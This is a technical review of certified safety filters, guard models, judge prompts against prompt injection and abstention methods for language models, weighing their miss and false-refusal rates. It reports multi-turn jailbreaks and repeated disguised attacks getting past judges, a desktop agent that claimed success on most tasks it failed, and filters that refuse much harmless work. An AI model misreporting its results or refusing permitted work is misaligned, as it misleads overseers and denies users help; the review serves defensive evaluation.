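The experiments used prompts from three public datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF) and responses from three small open models. To train each probe, the researchers sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled responses as safe or unsafe, both for training and for the final evaluation. Its labels matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%).

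The table gives results with 40 candidate tokens. Harmlessness is the share of responses that the judge called safe. The standard errors imply that the harmlessness figures come from about 200 prompts and the share of changed responses from about 500.

| Level α | HH-RLHF: harmless | Changed | Helpful | BeaverTails: harmless | Changed | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 0% | – | 86% | 0% | – |
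| 0.05 | 83.0% ± 2.7 | 17% | 50.0% | 86.5% ± 2.4 | 15% | 57.0% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% ± 2.2 | 36% | 47.5% | 85.5% ± 2.5 | 31% | 55.5% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% ± 1.7 | 56% | 45.0% | 90.0% ± 2.1 | 52% | 56.0% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% ± 1.4 | 69% | 43.0% | 92.5% ± 1.9 | 69% | 51.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% ± 1.4 | 87% | 42.0% | 95.0% ± 1.5 | 85% | 47.0% |

At α = 0.05 the filter was inert on both datasets. Runs with 10, 20 and 80 candidates gave harmlessness of 83.5%, 82.0% and 83.0% on HH-RLHF, and none of the four runs beat the unfiltered 84%. BeaverTails showed little sign of improvement even at α = 0.25, where the filter changed nearly a third of the responses. Harmlessness there was between 85.0% and 88.5%, depending on the number of candidates.

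The filter helped more at looser levels. At α = 0.45, the unsafe share on HH-RLHF fell from 16% to 6.5%, but a guarantee at that level allows the filter to disturb up to 45% of safe responses, and more than half of all responses changed. Helpfulness seemed to decline as α rose, but the standard errors were about 3.5 points, so only the larger differences are meaningful. A safety filter should cause part of this decline, because the judge's instructions counted help with a crime as helpful and a moral refusal as unhelpful.

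At α = 0.85, the fallback rate was 68% on HH-RLHF and 7.5% on BeaverTails. The standard error of the HH-RLHF figure suggests that it is the share of responses in which all 40 candidates failed at least once. Einbinder and colleagues advise against setting α to 0.85 because it does little to preserve the model's normal behaviour. On HH-RLHF, it was also no safer than 0.65.

### Most unsafe responses were probably interrupted

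On HH-RLHF, the probe's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.96 in every quarter of the response, so a weak probe does not explain the failure at α = 0.05. In the previous section's two-normal calculation, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches about 75% of harm while disturbing 5% of harmless items.

The filter seems to have interrupted nearly four in five unsafe responses on HH-RLHF and about three in four on BeaverTails. Einbinder and colleagues don't report these shares, but their other figures allow an estimate. They found that the rate of unnecessary interventions closely tracked α, so at α = 0.05 the filter would have changed about 5% of safe responses. On HH-RLHF, 84% of responses were safe, so these changes would make up about 4.2% of all responses. The filter changed 16.8% of all responses, which leaves 12.6% that would have been unsafe, out of the 16% that were unsafe to begin with. The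 same calculation gives the BeaverTails figure. Both estimates are rough because they combine samples of different sizes.

The replacement text was probably the main problem. If harmlessness on HH-RLHF truly did not change, at most a third of the interrupted unsafe responses became safe, and the share could be that high only if every interrupted safe response became unsafe.

Of six examples in the paper, three went from unsafe to safe with the filter and three went from safe to unsafe. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unfiltered model began giving advice on planning and avoiding capture. The filter, at α = 0.05, steered the response towards jewellery appraisal. Another user asked how to make a crack pipe. The unfiltered response started as if to comply but then warned that such pipes are illegal, and the judge rated it safe. At the same α, the filter rejected a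 token partway through. The new continuation also began with a warning but then gave an overview of how people build the pipes, and the judge rated it unsafe. The authors chose the six examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often either change happens.

One likely reason the replacements are poor is that the same threshold determines both when the filter intervenes and which new text it accepts. If the calibrated threshold is near the theoretical 0.21, a new token passes even when the probe estimates only about a one-in-four chance that the response will end safely. Resampling also favours the probe's mistakes, because a bad token passes whenever the probe scores it too high.

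The looser levels fit this explanation. If the filter interrupted every unsafe HH-RLHF response and a share α of the safe ones, it would change 37%, 54%, 71% and 87% of responses at the four levels from 0.25 to 0.85. It actually changed 36%, 56%, 69% and 87%, so it was probably already interrupting nearly all the unsafe responses at α = 0.25. Yet harmlessness rose from 89.5% to 96.0% between α = 0.25 and α = 0.65. Better replacements or earlier interruptions could explain that rise, since a higher threshold produces both.

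If the replacement standard is the problem, switching to a much higher threshold after the first rejection may fix it, though Einbinder and colleagues did not test this. Their loss counts a response as disturbed from the first rejected token, whatever happens afterwards, so the switch would not disturb any more safe responses and the guarantee would still hold. However, the filter would change the disturbed responses more heavily and might use the fallback more often.

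### Brief dips use up the budget

The probe's AUC also overstates how well the probe can work in this filter. Einbinder and colleagues computed the AUC from scores averaged over a quarter of the response, while the filter uses the lowest score at any single token. A safe response several hundred tokens long has several hundred chances to fall below the threshold, and a single low score causes a false intervention. Calibration therefore has to lower the threshold until 95% of safe responses stay above it at every token.

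For example, suppose a response consists of ten stretches with independent, normally distributed scores, and the detector has an AUC of 0.95 on each. To intervene in only 5% of safe responses, the filter can react to only about 0.5% of safe stretches. If just one stretch of an unsafe response is harmful, the filter catches about 43% of unsafe responses, compared with 75% when it judges a single stretch. Harm that runs through the whole response would be much easier to catch, because the filter would have ten chances to detect it. Real scores at neighbouring tokens are also far from independent, and Einbinder and colleagues trained their probe to avoid sudden changes between them.

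Guard models that check text as it streams out have the same difficulty. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe response as a false positive if a guard flags it at any point. On the paper's own test set, the guards WildGuard-7B and Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen both had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and detection) above 95% when they judged complete responses. When they judged the same kind of material as it grew, they flagged about 45% of the safe responses at some point.

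Some early alarms have little to do with the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes another streaming guard, reports that 37.4% of an intermediate version's false positives came within the first three tokens, when the score could reflect little besides the prompt.

Kavumba and colleagues reduce the problem by counting a response as unsafe only after two consecutive flags, so a dip at a single token has no effect. Conformal calibration would also work with such a rule, as long as the operator applied the same rule to the calibration responses.

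### Small gains would be hard to see

The tests may also have missed a real but modest benefit. Only the 17% of HH-RLHF responses that changed could have moved from safe to unsafe or back. Even with that limit, results from 200 prompts cannot rule out a true gain of nearly five percentage points at α = 0.05. If the gain were that large and few safe responses got worse, the filter would have repaired about 40% of the unsafe responses it interrupted. Detecting a rise from 84% to 87% four times out of five would require more than 2,000 prompts for each model, filtered and unfiltered, if their prompts were sampled separately.

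The judge's mistakes make small gains even harder to detect. The judge disagreed with the researchers 8.6% of the time. If it mislabels safe and unsafe responses equally often, at that rate, the measured gain is about a sixth smaller than the true gain.

### When the detector is the weak part

A certified alarm can also miss most of what it should catch. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer. The researchers calibrated it only on successful runs, so that with 95% confidence it would interrupt at most a share α of such runs. Their agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, and in 64 of those failures it claimed success.

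| Level α | False alarms observed | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 6.6% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 15.9% | 61% |

The underlying risk score had an AUC of about 0.83 when it could use the whole run. The detection rates are close to what the two-normal calculation gives for such a score at the observed false alarm rates, so a mediocre score is enough to explain them. Detection also varied widely between tasks. At α = 0.10 the alarm detected 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications and 22% on browser tasks. Although its certificate was valid, it detected none on media-player or document tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and without obvious signs of trouble.

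The results after an alarm were more encouraging. When Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks at α = 0.20, the alarm went off in 38 of them, triggering a correction by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. The agent completed 23 of the 70 tasks, though some of those successes may be due to chance differences between runs. Value-filtered decoding doesn't use a stronger model. Its replacement tokens come from the same model that was heading toward an unsafe response.

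### The case for value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues make a reasonable case for their method, value-filtered decoding, on other grounds. They compared it with ARGS, Controlled decoding and CARDS, which also steer a model as it writes. All four methods used the same value estimates, but the other three changed every response, while value-filtered decoding left 83% of HH-RLHF responses untouched at α = 0.05 and 44% at α = 0.45. Its outputs were also closer to the base model's, including at the same level of safety. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as the other methods' or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

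None of the three rival methods bounds unnecessary interventions, so an operator who mainly wants to protect a model's style and helpfulness might well choose this one and accept a loose level. At the strict level of α = 0.05, however, the method doesn't seem to improve on having no filter.

The authors also argue that a hard threshold is less sensitive to errors in the value estimate, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. To test this, they added random noise to the estimates and compared the results with Controlled decoding. Their filter scored higher on harmlessness in 14 of 15 comparisons. On HH-RLHF, its harmlessness stayed between 92.5% and 94.5% even with noise twice as large as the normal variation in the scores. But none of the noise tests used an α below 0.45. They used 0.45 for HH-RLHF, 0.65 for BeaverTails and 0.85 for PKU-SafeRLHF, and the authors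 advise against using 0.85.

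## What does a guaranteed limit on missed harm cost ordinary users?

Value-filtered decoding limits how many safe responses the filter disturbs. A miss bound instead limits how much harm gets through, and meeting it can require blocking harmless traffic. In the two-normal calculation, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 blocked 63% of harmless traffic when it could miss only 1% of harm. Detectors in published tests block less, partly because the tests allow them to miss more harm, often 10% to 30%, and partly because some of the detectors are very good.

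### Certified prompts for a judge model

Jawad and colleagues certify judges that are general-purpose language models. These judges give only a verdict, so the operator can adjust only the system prompt. The goal is to find the prompt that lets the most harmless inputs through while keeping the miss rate at or below α. All their certificates use δ = 0.10.

Their first procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), has four steps:

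1. Draw 20 random resamples of the training data and run an automatic prompt optimiser on each, which gives 20 candidate prompts.
2. Run every candidate on held-out attacks and count the misses.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each candidate's miss rate, with δ/20 = 0.005 in place of δ.
4. Discard the candidates whose bound exceeds α, and deploy the one that passes the most held-out harmless inputs.

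Correcting for testing 20 prompts at once makes each test harder to pass. Deepset, a small collection of direct attacks on chatbots, has 149 held-out attacks. At α = 10%, a prompt tested alone could miss nine of them and still pass, but a prompt tested in a pool of 20 can miss only five, or 3.4%.

If no candidate passes, CPS returns nothing. This happened in four of 12 settings, for different reasons. Deepset had so few attacks that the test was hard to pass at α = 10%. BIPIA, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions inside ordinary documents, has 903 held-out attacks, so at α = 20% a candidate could miss about 16.5% of them and still pass. With gpt-5.4-mini as the judge, none of the 20 candidates passed. More data would hardly have helped, because no prompt in the pool was strict enough.

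The second procedure, CRISP, tries to write the missing prompt. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to block fewer harmless inputs, and the most promising uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. But each new prompt now depends on how earlier ones performed on the held-out attacks, so the search could gradually fit those particular attacks and make the miss counts too low.

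CRISP therefore uses the held-out attacks only through a reusable holdout, a procedure that reveals very little about them. The procedure first computes an upper bound from the training attacks. If that bound is above α, the prompt fails and the held-out attacks are not used. Otherwise, the procedure compares the training bound with the bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is higher, the procedure returns only that fact, and the search keeps the training bound. If not, it returns a rounded version of the held-out miss rate, which uses up part of a limited budget. Each use of the holdout also takes a share of δ, and the shares shrink, so later prompts must pass a stricter test.

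### Safety beyond the target

The table gives results for both procedures on held-out test data. Each cell shows the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless inputs passed.

| Data and judge | α | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| BIPIA, gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | 1% / 78% |
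| | 20% | none certified | 14% / 85% |
| | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| Deepset, gpt-4o-mini | 10% | none certified | 2% / 83% |
| | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| Deepset, gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | 4% / 94% |
| | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

In the top row, CRISP blocks 42% of harmless inputs. CPS met the same 10% limit on missed attacks while blocking 16%, so the limit doesn't explain most of CRISP's loss. CRISP's prompt missed only 2% of attacks, although the operator would have accepted 10%. On the test set of 294 attacks and 303 harmless inputs, it stopped about 12 more attacks than the CPS prompt and blocked about 79 more harmless inputs.

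Certification accounts for part of the gap. With 903 held-out attacks, CPS can certify a prompt at 10% only if it misses at most 7.4% of them. CRISP needs a larger margin because its prompts must first pass on the training data, which contains only 301 attacks. Under the paper's formulas, the first prompt to reach the held-out attacks may miss at most 6.6% of the training attacks, and the eleventh at most 4.3%. On Deepset, which has 58 training attacks, even a prompt that misses nothing can't pass after the first four consultations. The rest of the gap arises because the search didn't find a prompt closer to the limit.

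The overshoot recurred across data splits. Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA split 50 times and reran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini. At α = 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 draws. All 49 stayed within the bound on test data, with an average miss rate of 9%. At α = 30%, the average was 15%. Both averages were about half the permitted miss rate.

More searching can recover some of the lost usefulness. In a separate BIPIA run with gpt-5.4-mini at α = 20%, the first certified prompt passed 50% of harmless inputs and missed 1% of attacks. After ten rounds, CRISP had found a certified prompt that passed 83% and missed 11%, and another 30 rounds brought no improvement. Both prompts had the same certificate, so a reader couldn't tell them apart from the certificate alone.

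The certificate covers only one attempt per attack. To test repeated attempts, Jawad and colleagues took 30 BIPIA attacks and submitted up to 100 disguised versions of each, counting a success if any version got through. Against prompts from two ordinary optimisers, the success rate reached 80%, in one case after only 40 tries. Against CRISP's prompt for α = 10%, it stayed at or below 7%, or about two attacks in 30. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 87% of the time, so the judge's mistakes must cluster on a few attacks. The excess strictness that blocks so many harmless inputs may also have protected this prompt against repeated attempts, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that protection.

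### Stopping a conversation in time

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several turns. In an example from *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026), a user starts by asking about sports rivalries and ends by asking how to frame an athlete with faked video. The paper's method, also called Conf-Guard, scores the conversation after the model writes each response but before the user sees it. The first time the score is at or below the threshold, the filter withholds that response and ends the conversation.

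Calibration uses only malicious conversations, each labelled with the last turn at which the filter can stop it before the user sees an unsafe response. The usual conformal rule then sets the threshold. With 416 conversations and γ = 1 − α = 0.95, the filter must stop at least 397 of them in time. It then has a probability of at least γ of stopping a new malicious conversation in time.

The theorem bounds the miss rate, counted per conversation and averaged over calibration sets. An attack that the chatbot itself refuses also counts as stopped, so a cautious chatbot can have a more lenient filter.

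Halting conversations at random would also satisfy the theorem, but it would turn away a share γ of harmless users. To check whether the filter did better than this, Zhang and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 1 and measured the false refusals. The table shows their results for a score that combines WildGuard's verdict probability with a measure of how unusual each response is. They had instructed the target chatbots to comply with the final request, so most of the protection had to come from the filter.

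| Source of the conversations | Guaranteed cap on attack success at 5% false refusals | Measured at 1% false refusals | At 5% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini models | 14.5% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| Human attackers and real users | 55.5% | 75.3% | 47.2% | 19.1% |

Random halting with the same three caps would refuse 97%, 85.5% and 44.5% of harmless conversations instead of 5%. (The measured 3.4% in the first row exceeds its 3% cap by less than the sampling error.) Conf-Guard is clearly better than chance on every dataset, but it combines a strict cap with few false refusals only on the first.

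The two synthetic datasets are probably too easy. The same language models wrote both the attacks and the harmless conversations, and the harmless ones simply ask for information on a topic. The measure of unusualness compares each response with a reference set from the same source. The third dataset combines attacks by human testers with harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Used as a plain judge by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 halted none of the synthetic harmless conversations but 13.5% of those from WildChat.

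The paper's sports example suggests that Conf-Guard could also cut off harmless conversations. Conf-Guard ended that conversation at the second turn, when the user asked for historical examples of teams or fans unsettling their opponents. An ordinary fan could easily ask the same question, though the paper presents the stop as early detection of harm.

### Resampling instead of refusing

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) try to avoid refusals. A guard model checks each claim in a response as the language model writes it. The method deletes the latest claim and samples another unless the guard's score for "safe" exceeds its highest score for any category of harm by a set margin. If replacements keep failing this check, the method perturbs the language model's internal state to make the text more varied.

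The certified risk of a response y to a prompt x is

R = 1 − G(safe | x, y),

where G is the guard's probability that the response is safe. Kang and colleagues average R over responses to calibration prompts and compute a high-probability upper bound on the true average. They need no human labels, which makes calibration cheap. Their theorem reads like a limit on each response, but the proof bounds only the average. A certified risk of 5% could mean that the guard gives every response a 5% chance of being unsafe, or that it is sure one response in 20 is.

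The certificate covers the guard's verdicts, not actual harm. The same guard decides which claims survive, so harm it misses can stay in the text without counting towards the certified risk. Suppose half of a model's drafts in response to an attack are harmful, and the guard confidently rejects nine in ten of those and approves everything else. Out of 100 drafts, it approves 50 harmless ones and five harmful ones. If the final responses have the same mix, about 9% are harmful, although the certified risk is close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification depends heavily on the guard's quality.

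They tested the method on harmful requests with added text designed to jailbreak the model. By the guard's own measure, the method had the lowest risk of the six compared, and when the target was 10%, risk stayed below it in every configuration they tried. The method took about seven seconds per response, or under five when the guard reused earlier computation. Generating ten responses and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds. The paper gives no time for the unfiltered model, so the extra wait for an ordinary user is unknown.

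The effect on quality is also unknown. Kang and colleagues describe the outputs as high-quality but report no measure of helpfulness or fluency and no test on harmless prompts. Instead, they offer a theorem that, without the perturbation step, the method's responses follow the original model's distribution, restricted to responses the guard approves.

Resampling one claim at a time doesn't generally produce the same mix of responses as the original model's approved responses, because it replaces only the latest claim. Suppose a response opens with A or B, each half the time, and the guard accepts both. The next claim always passes after A, but only one time in ten after B. Of the original model's approved responses, 91% would open with A. The claim-by-claim method opens with A only half the time, because after B it keeps the opening and resamples the next claim until one passes. It can therefore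 produce text that the original model would rarely write. The method doesn't change responses that the guard never flags, so its effect on harmless users depends on how often the guard flags their answers by mistake.

### Good detectors make the bound cheap

Comparing a certified filter with the same filter before certification gives a fair estimate of how many more harmless inputs the miss bound blocks. On BIPIA, Jawad and colleagues' simple starting prompt passed 90% of harmless inputs and missed 60% of attacks. The CPS prompt for α = 20% passed 86% and missed 12%, so the bound reduced the share of harmless inputs passed by four percentage points. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect such attacks, also passed 86% but missed 15%, with no guarantee. Still, blocking one harmless document in seven would annoy most users, whether the bound or the judge is responsible.

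We can use the two-normal model to compare these results on one scale. If a filter has a miss rate m and a false refusal rate f, its separation is d = Φ⁻¹(1 − m) + Φ⁻¹(1 − f). We can then use d to roughly estimate each filter's false refusal rate at a 5% miss rate.

| Filter | Implied separation d | Harmless traffic blocked at 5% misses |
|---|---|---|
| CRISP on Deepset, gpt-5.4-mini, α = 20% | 4.0 | 1% |
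| Conf-Guard, GPT conversations | 3.5 | 3% |
| Conf-Guard, Gemini conversations | 2.8 | 13% |
| CPS on BIPIA, gpt-4o-mini, α = 10% | 2.5 | 18% |
| Conf-Guard, human attackers and real users | 1.7 | 47% |

Some filters can meet a guaranteed limit on missed harm and still block few harmless inputs. The filter in the first row blocked only one of 77, although the true rate could be as high as 6%. The last row comes closest to real chatbot use, and there a filter held to the same limit would block nearly half of harmless conversations.

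Schirmer and colleagues' monitors depend on the detector in the same way, even though they limit false alarms rather than misses. The monitor caught nearly all unsafe outputs on one dataset when it used a small model trained to spot harm token by token. When it used Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, detection on conversations with human attackers levelled off below 80%. Capping misses at 10% on those conversations would have required a higher false-alarm rate than any the researchers tried.

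## How often must a model abstain to keep its error rate within a bound?

With a good enough detector, a safety filter can keep its rate of missed harmful requests within a strict bound and lose little usefulness. But if a model's error rate when it answers every question is above the bound, it must leave some minimum share of questions unanswered, however well its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

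### Conformal abstention and its joint bound

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use conformal prediction to decide when a language model should abstain. To compute their agreement score, the match count, Gemini Pro answered each question once at temperature zero and ten more times with some randomness, then judged how many of the ten matched the first answer. A variant, the expected match count, takes less computation. The model estimates the number of matches in a single query, and the score is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

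Conformal risk control then bounds the joint error rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets. The last column, which the paper doesn't report, divides the joint error rate by the share of questions answered.

| Dataset and level α | Score | Unanswered | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
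| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 12% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 12% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | – |

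Every row meets its joint bound. But on TriviaQA, tightening the level from 20% to 10% made the model withhold more than five times as many answers, and a larger share of the answers it still gave were wrong. When it answered nearly everything, about 20% of its answers were wrong, so withholding two-thirds of them did not make the rest more reliable. The expected match count apparently identified the worst answers but couldn't rank the others.

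With the plain match count, the model had to abstain on every question to keep its error rate within 10%. Results from smaller calibration sets suggest that all ten samples agreed with the first answer on roughly 80% of questions, and that about 12% of all questions had unanimous but wrong answers. No threshold can separate answers that all score ten out of ten, so the model had to answer all of these questions or none, and answering them all would have exceeded the limit.

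Later methods bound different quantities, and some report when they can't meet the bound instead of abstaining. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) gives the user a set of candidate answers and bounds the probability that none of them is correct. If the bound can't be met even with the maximum number of samples per question, the method produces no sets. The bound doesn't limit how many wrong answers can appear alongside a correct one. Other work bounds selective risk, which is closer to what a user of a question-answering system experiences.

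### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Plain conformal risk control can't bound selective risk, because abstaining more can raise the error rate among the remaining answers, as it did on TriviaQA. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gets around this with a fixed-sequence test, a form of Learn then Test that doesn't have to divide δ among the candidates:

1. Fix 200 evenly spaced thresholds in advance, and drop any that fewer than 20 calibration answers pass.
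2. Start with the strictest. Compute an upper confidence bound, at level 1 − δ, on the error rate among the answers that pass it.
3. If the bound is at most α, certify this threshold and move to the next looser one.
4. Stop at the first failure and deploy the loosest threshold certified so far.

Suppose some of the thresholds have a true error rate above α. The scan can certify one of them only if it certifies the first one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds even if the error rate rises and falls from one threshold to the next.

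Starting the scan at the strictest threshold can end it too early, even when a looser threshold would have passed. The strictest threshold leaves the fewest answers to test, so its confidence bound is the widest, and the scan stops if it fails.

### When only the lucky failures get through

The test limits the chance of certifying a bad threshold, but not the error rate among the systems that pass. Wang and colleagues give an example in which this difference matters.

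In their example, a model gets 40% of questions wrong, its score is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, and the limit on selective risk is 20%. The only candidate threshold lets every answer through. The procedure checks 20 labelled answers and certifies the threshold only if the upper bound on the error rate is below 20%. With δ = 0.05, that requires all 20 to be correct, which gives a bound of 13.9%. If certification fails, the system abstains on every question.

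A model this bad gets 20 out of 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, so the system almost never answers. When it does, it is wrong 40% of the time. Selective risk ignores abstentions, so the system's selective risk averaged over all calibration draws is also 40%, twice the limit.

If certification goes wrong with probability at most δ, Wang and colleagues show that the overall selective risk is at most

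α + (1 − α)δ / r,

where r is the share of questions answered, averaged over all calibration draws. With α = 20% and δ = 5%, this gives 28% if r is one half and 60% if r is one tenth. An organisation that tests many weak models and deploys whichever pass should worry about this. If hardly any of them deserve a certificate, a large share of the certificates it issues may be false.

### The abstention floor

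If a model's error rate is above the limit, it must leave some minimum share of questions unanswered, and better statistics can't reduce that minimum. Suppose a model would get 24 of 100 questions wrong and the limit is 10%. Its 76 correct answers must make up at least 90% of the answers it gives, so it can give at most 76/0.9 = 84.4 answers and must leave at least 15.6% of the questions unanswered.

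Kotte proves the general version. Let p be the share of inputs the model answers. The wrong answers it gives amount to at most αp of all inputs, and the wrong answers it withholds can't exceed the 1 − p it withholds in total. So the base risk satisfies

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

which rearranges to

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

The proof also covers graded losses between 0 and 1. If the loss cannot exceed some M below 1, M replaces the 1 in the denominator and the floor rises.

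The 24% in the example is the base risk of Qwen2.5-72B on CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for finding names in text. The 3B model from the same family has a base risk of 42%, so it must abstain on at least 35.6% of inputs to meet the same 10% limit. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, five models had an average base risk of 80.4%, which gives a minimum abstention rate of 78.2% at that limit.

A system reaches the floor only if its score ranks every wrong answer below every correct one. If the score is random, the system can meet the limit only by always abstaining. A better model lowers the floor, but more calibration data does not. In Kotte's tests, average base risk fell from 49% for the 3B Qwen model to 36% for the 14B one.

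If μ is below α, the model may answer everything. On a JSON extraction task with a base risk of 3.3%, Kotte's procedure certified the models without any abstention. In such cases the filter withholds nothing. Its certificate is still evidence that the model meets the limit, but a confidence bound on the plain error rate would provide the same evidence.

### What certification adds to the floor

Real systems abstain more than the minimum required, partly because their scores rank answers imperfectly and partly because certification needs a safety margin. Results from Wang and colleagues on TriviaQA, with selective risk limited to 20%, give a rough idea of how much each factor adds. Their uncertified comparison picks the loosest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration data. The same rule misses its 20% target in their constructed example, where selective risk reaches 20.8%. Their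 certified method first verifies a strict threshold on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of answers.

| Model | Base risk | Abstention floor | Abstention, uncertified | Abstention, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 24% | 36% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 61% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 42% | 63% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 43% | 65% | 99.6% |

For the smallest model, the strict starting threshold passed in only two of 100 random data splits, so the system nearly always abstained. The last column probably overstates how often a certified system must abstain, because versions of Learn then Test answered more questions than this method in 51 of 60 comparisons across datasets and levels.

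A certified method can abstain even when the model could meet the error limit by answering every question. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong 16% of the time, so it could have answered everything and stayed within the 20% limit. The main version of the certified method answered 77.5% of questions, with an error rate of 7.8%. A version that started from the loosest threshold it could verify answered 99.97%.

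### The 716 configurations

Kotte measured how often certification succeeds, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets for finding names, extracting JSON, answering questions and multiple-choice classification. With up to six scores per model and error limits of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, this gave 716 configurations. Kotte ran the fixed-sequence test on each one with δ = 0.1 and three different confidence bounds.

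The Hoeffding bound assumes that losses vary as widely as possible. The empirical Bernstein bound uses their measured variance but adds an extra term that shrinks with more data. The third method, which Kotte calls e-CRC, places a series of bets that the losses will average less than α. It certifies a threshold if its stake grows to 1/δ times its starting amount, here tenfold, which is unlikely if the true error rate is above α.

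| Limit α | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | e-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 716 | 51 (7%) | 72 (10%) | 80 (11%) |
| 30% | 179 | 42 (23%) | 35 (20%) | 41 (23%) |
| 40% | 179 | 57 (32%) | 48 (27%) | 55 (31%) |

At the strict limits, the best bound, e-CRC, certified only 80 of the 716 configurations. None of the 80 exceeded its limit on the test data in the main run. Most were easy cases, since 72 came from the 88 configurations with low-variance losses and eight came from the other 628. JSON extraction was the only dataset with a low average variance.

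Kotte attributes the scarcity of certifications to the floor on abstention, since base risk was far above the limit on most tasks. At a 10% limit, the average floor was 40% for finding names, 58% for question answering and 36% for classification. But a high floor only means that the model must abstain often. A model with a good score and enough data could still be certified to answer the remaining questions.

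The scan may explain some of the failures. At a 10% limit, the Hoeffding bound needs at least 150 answers to certify a threshold, even if every answer is perfect. The Bernstein bound needs 71 and e-CRC needs 49. The scan starts at the strictest threshold with at least 20 answers, so it can stop at the first step for lack of data. The counts fairly record what this procedure achieved, but they don't show that the other configurations were impossible to certify.

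Looser limits help the harder tasks somewhat. With a 30% limit, the best bound certified 16% of the configurations for finding names, 8% for question answering and 11% for classification. With a 40% limit, the shares were 28%, 13% and 19%. Kotte suggests that such limits are still useful for triage when the alternative is no guarantee. That seems generous for finding names, where the average risk without abstaining was 46%, so a 40% limit is only a slight improvement. The certificates also depend on deployment data resembling the calibration data, and 14 of 16 transfers to a different dataset exceeded the limit.

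### Refusing programming tasks

In code generation, the filter can run the programs, which gives it a much better score. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write 64 programs and 64 tests for each task. They group programs that produce identical outputs on the tests, and use the share of programs in a group as the score. If no group is large enough, the model refuses the task.

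Some of the model's tests are invalid. For example, a test of a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number might use a negative n. Given that input, one correct program could raise an error, another could return zero, and a third could recurse endlessly. The full method therefore drops tests on which many programs crash or the outputs differ widely.

The loss is the probability that three random attempts at a task would all fail, or zero if the model refuses the task. Zhou and colleagues calibrated the threshold with Learn then Test at α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. On MBPP, a set of nearly 1,000 short Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to refuse more than 80% of tasks when the score was perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own text. It had to refuse only 30% when the score was based on running the programs.

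The formula limits the share of all tasks, including refused ones, that the model accepts and then fails, although the paper describes the guarantee as a limit on the failure rate among accepted tasks. Under a 20% limit, a model that refuses 30% of tasks could still fail all three attempts on as many as 29% of the tasks it accepts. Refusing any 80% of tasks also meets the limit, because the model then accepts only 20%. Using perplexity to decide which tasks to refuse required refusing more than 80%.

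With the better score, the model also refuses many tasks it could do. In the main MBPP experiment, with invalid tests removed, three attempts had more than a 20% chance of all failing on only 49% of the tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder refused. On HumanEval, a smaller set of programming problems, the figure was 73%.

### Is refusing to certify the right outcome?

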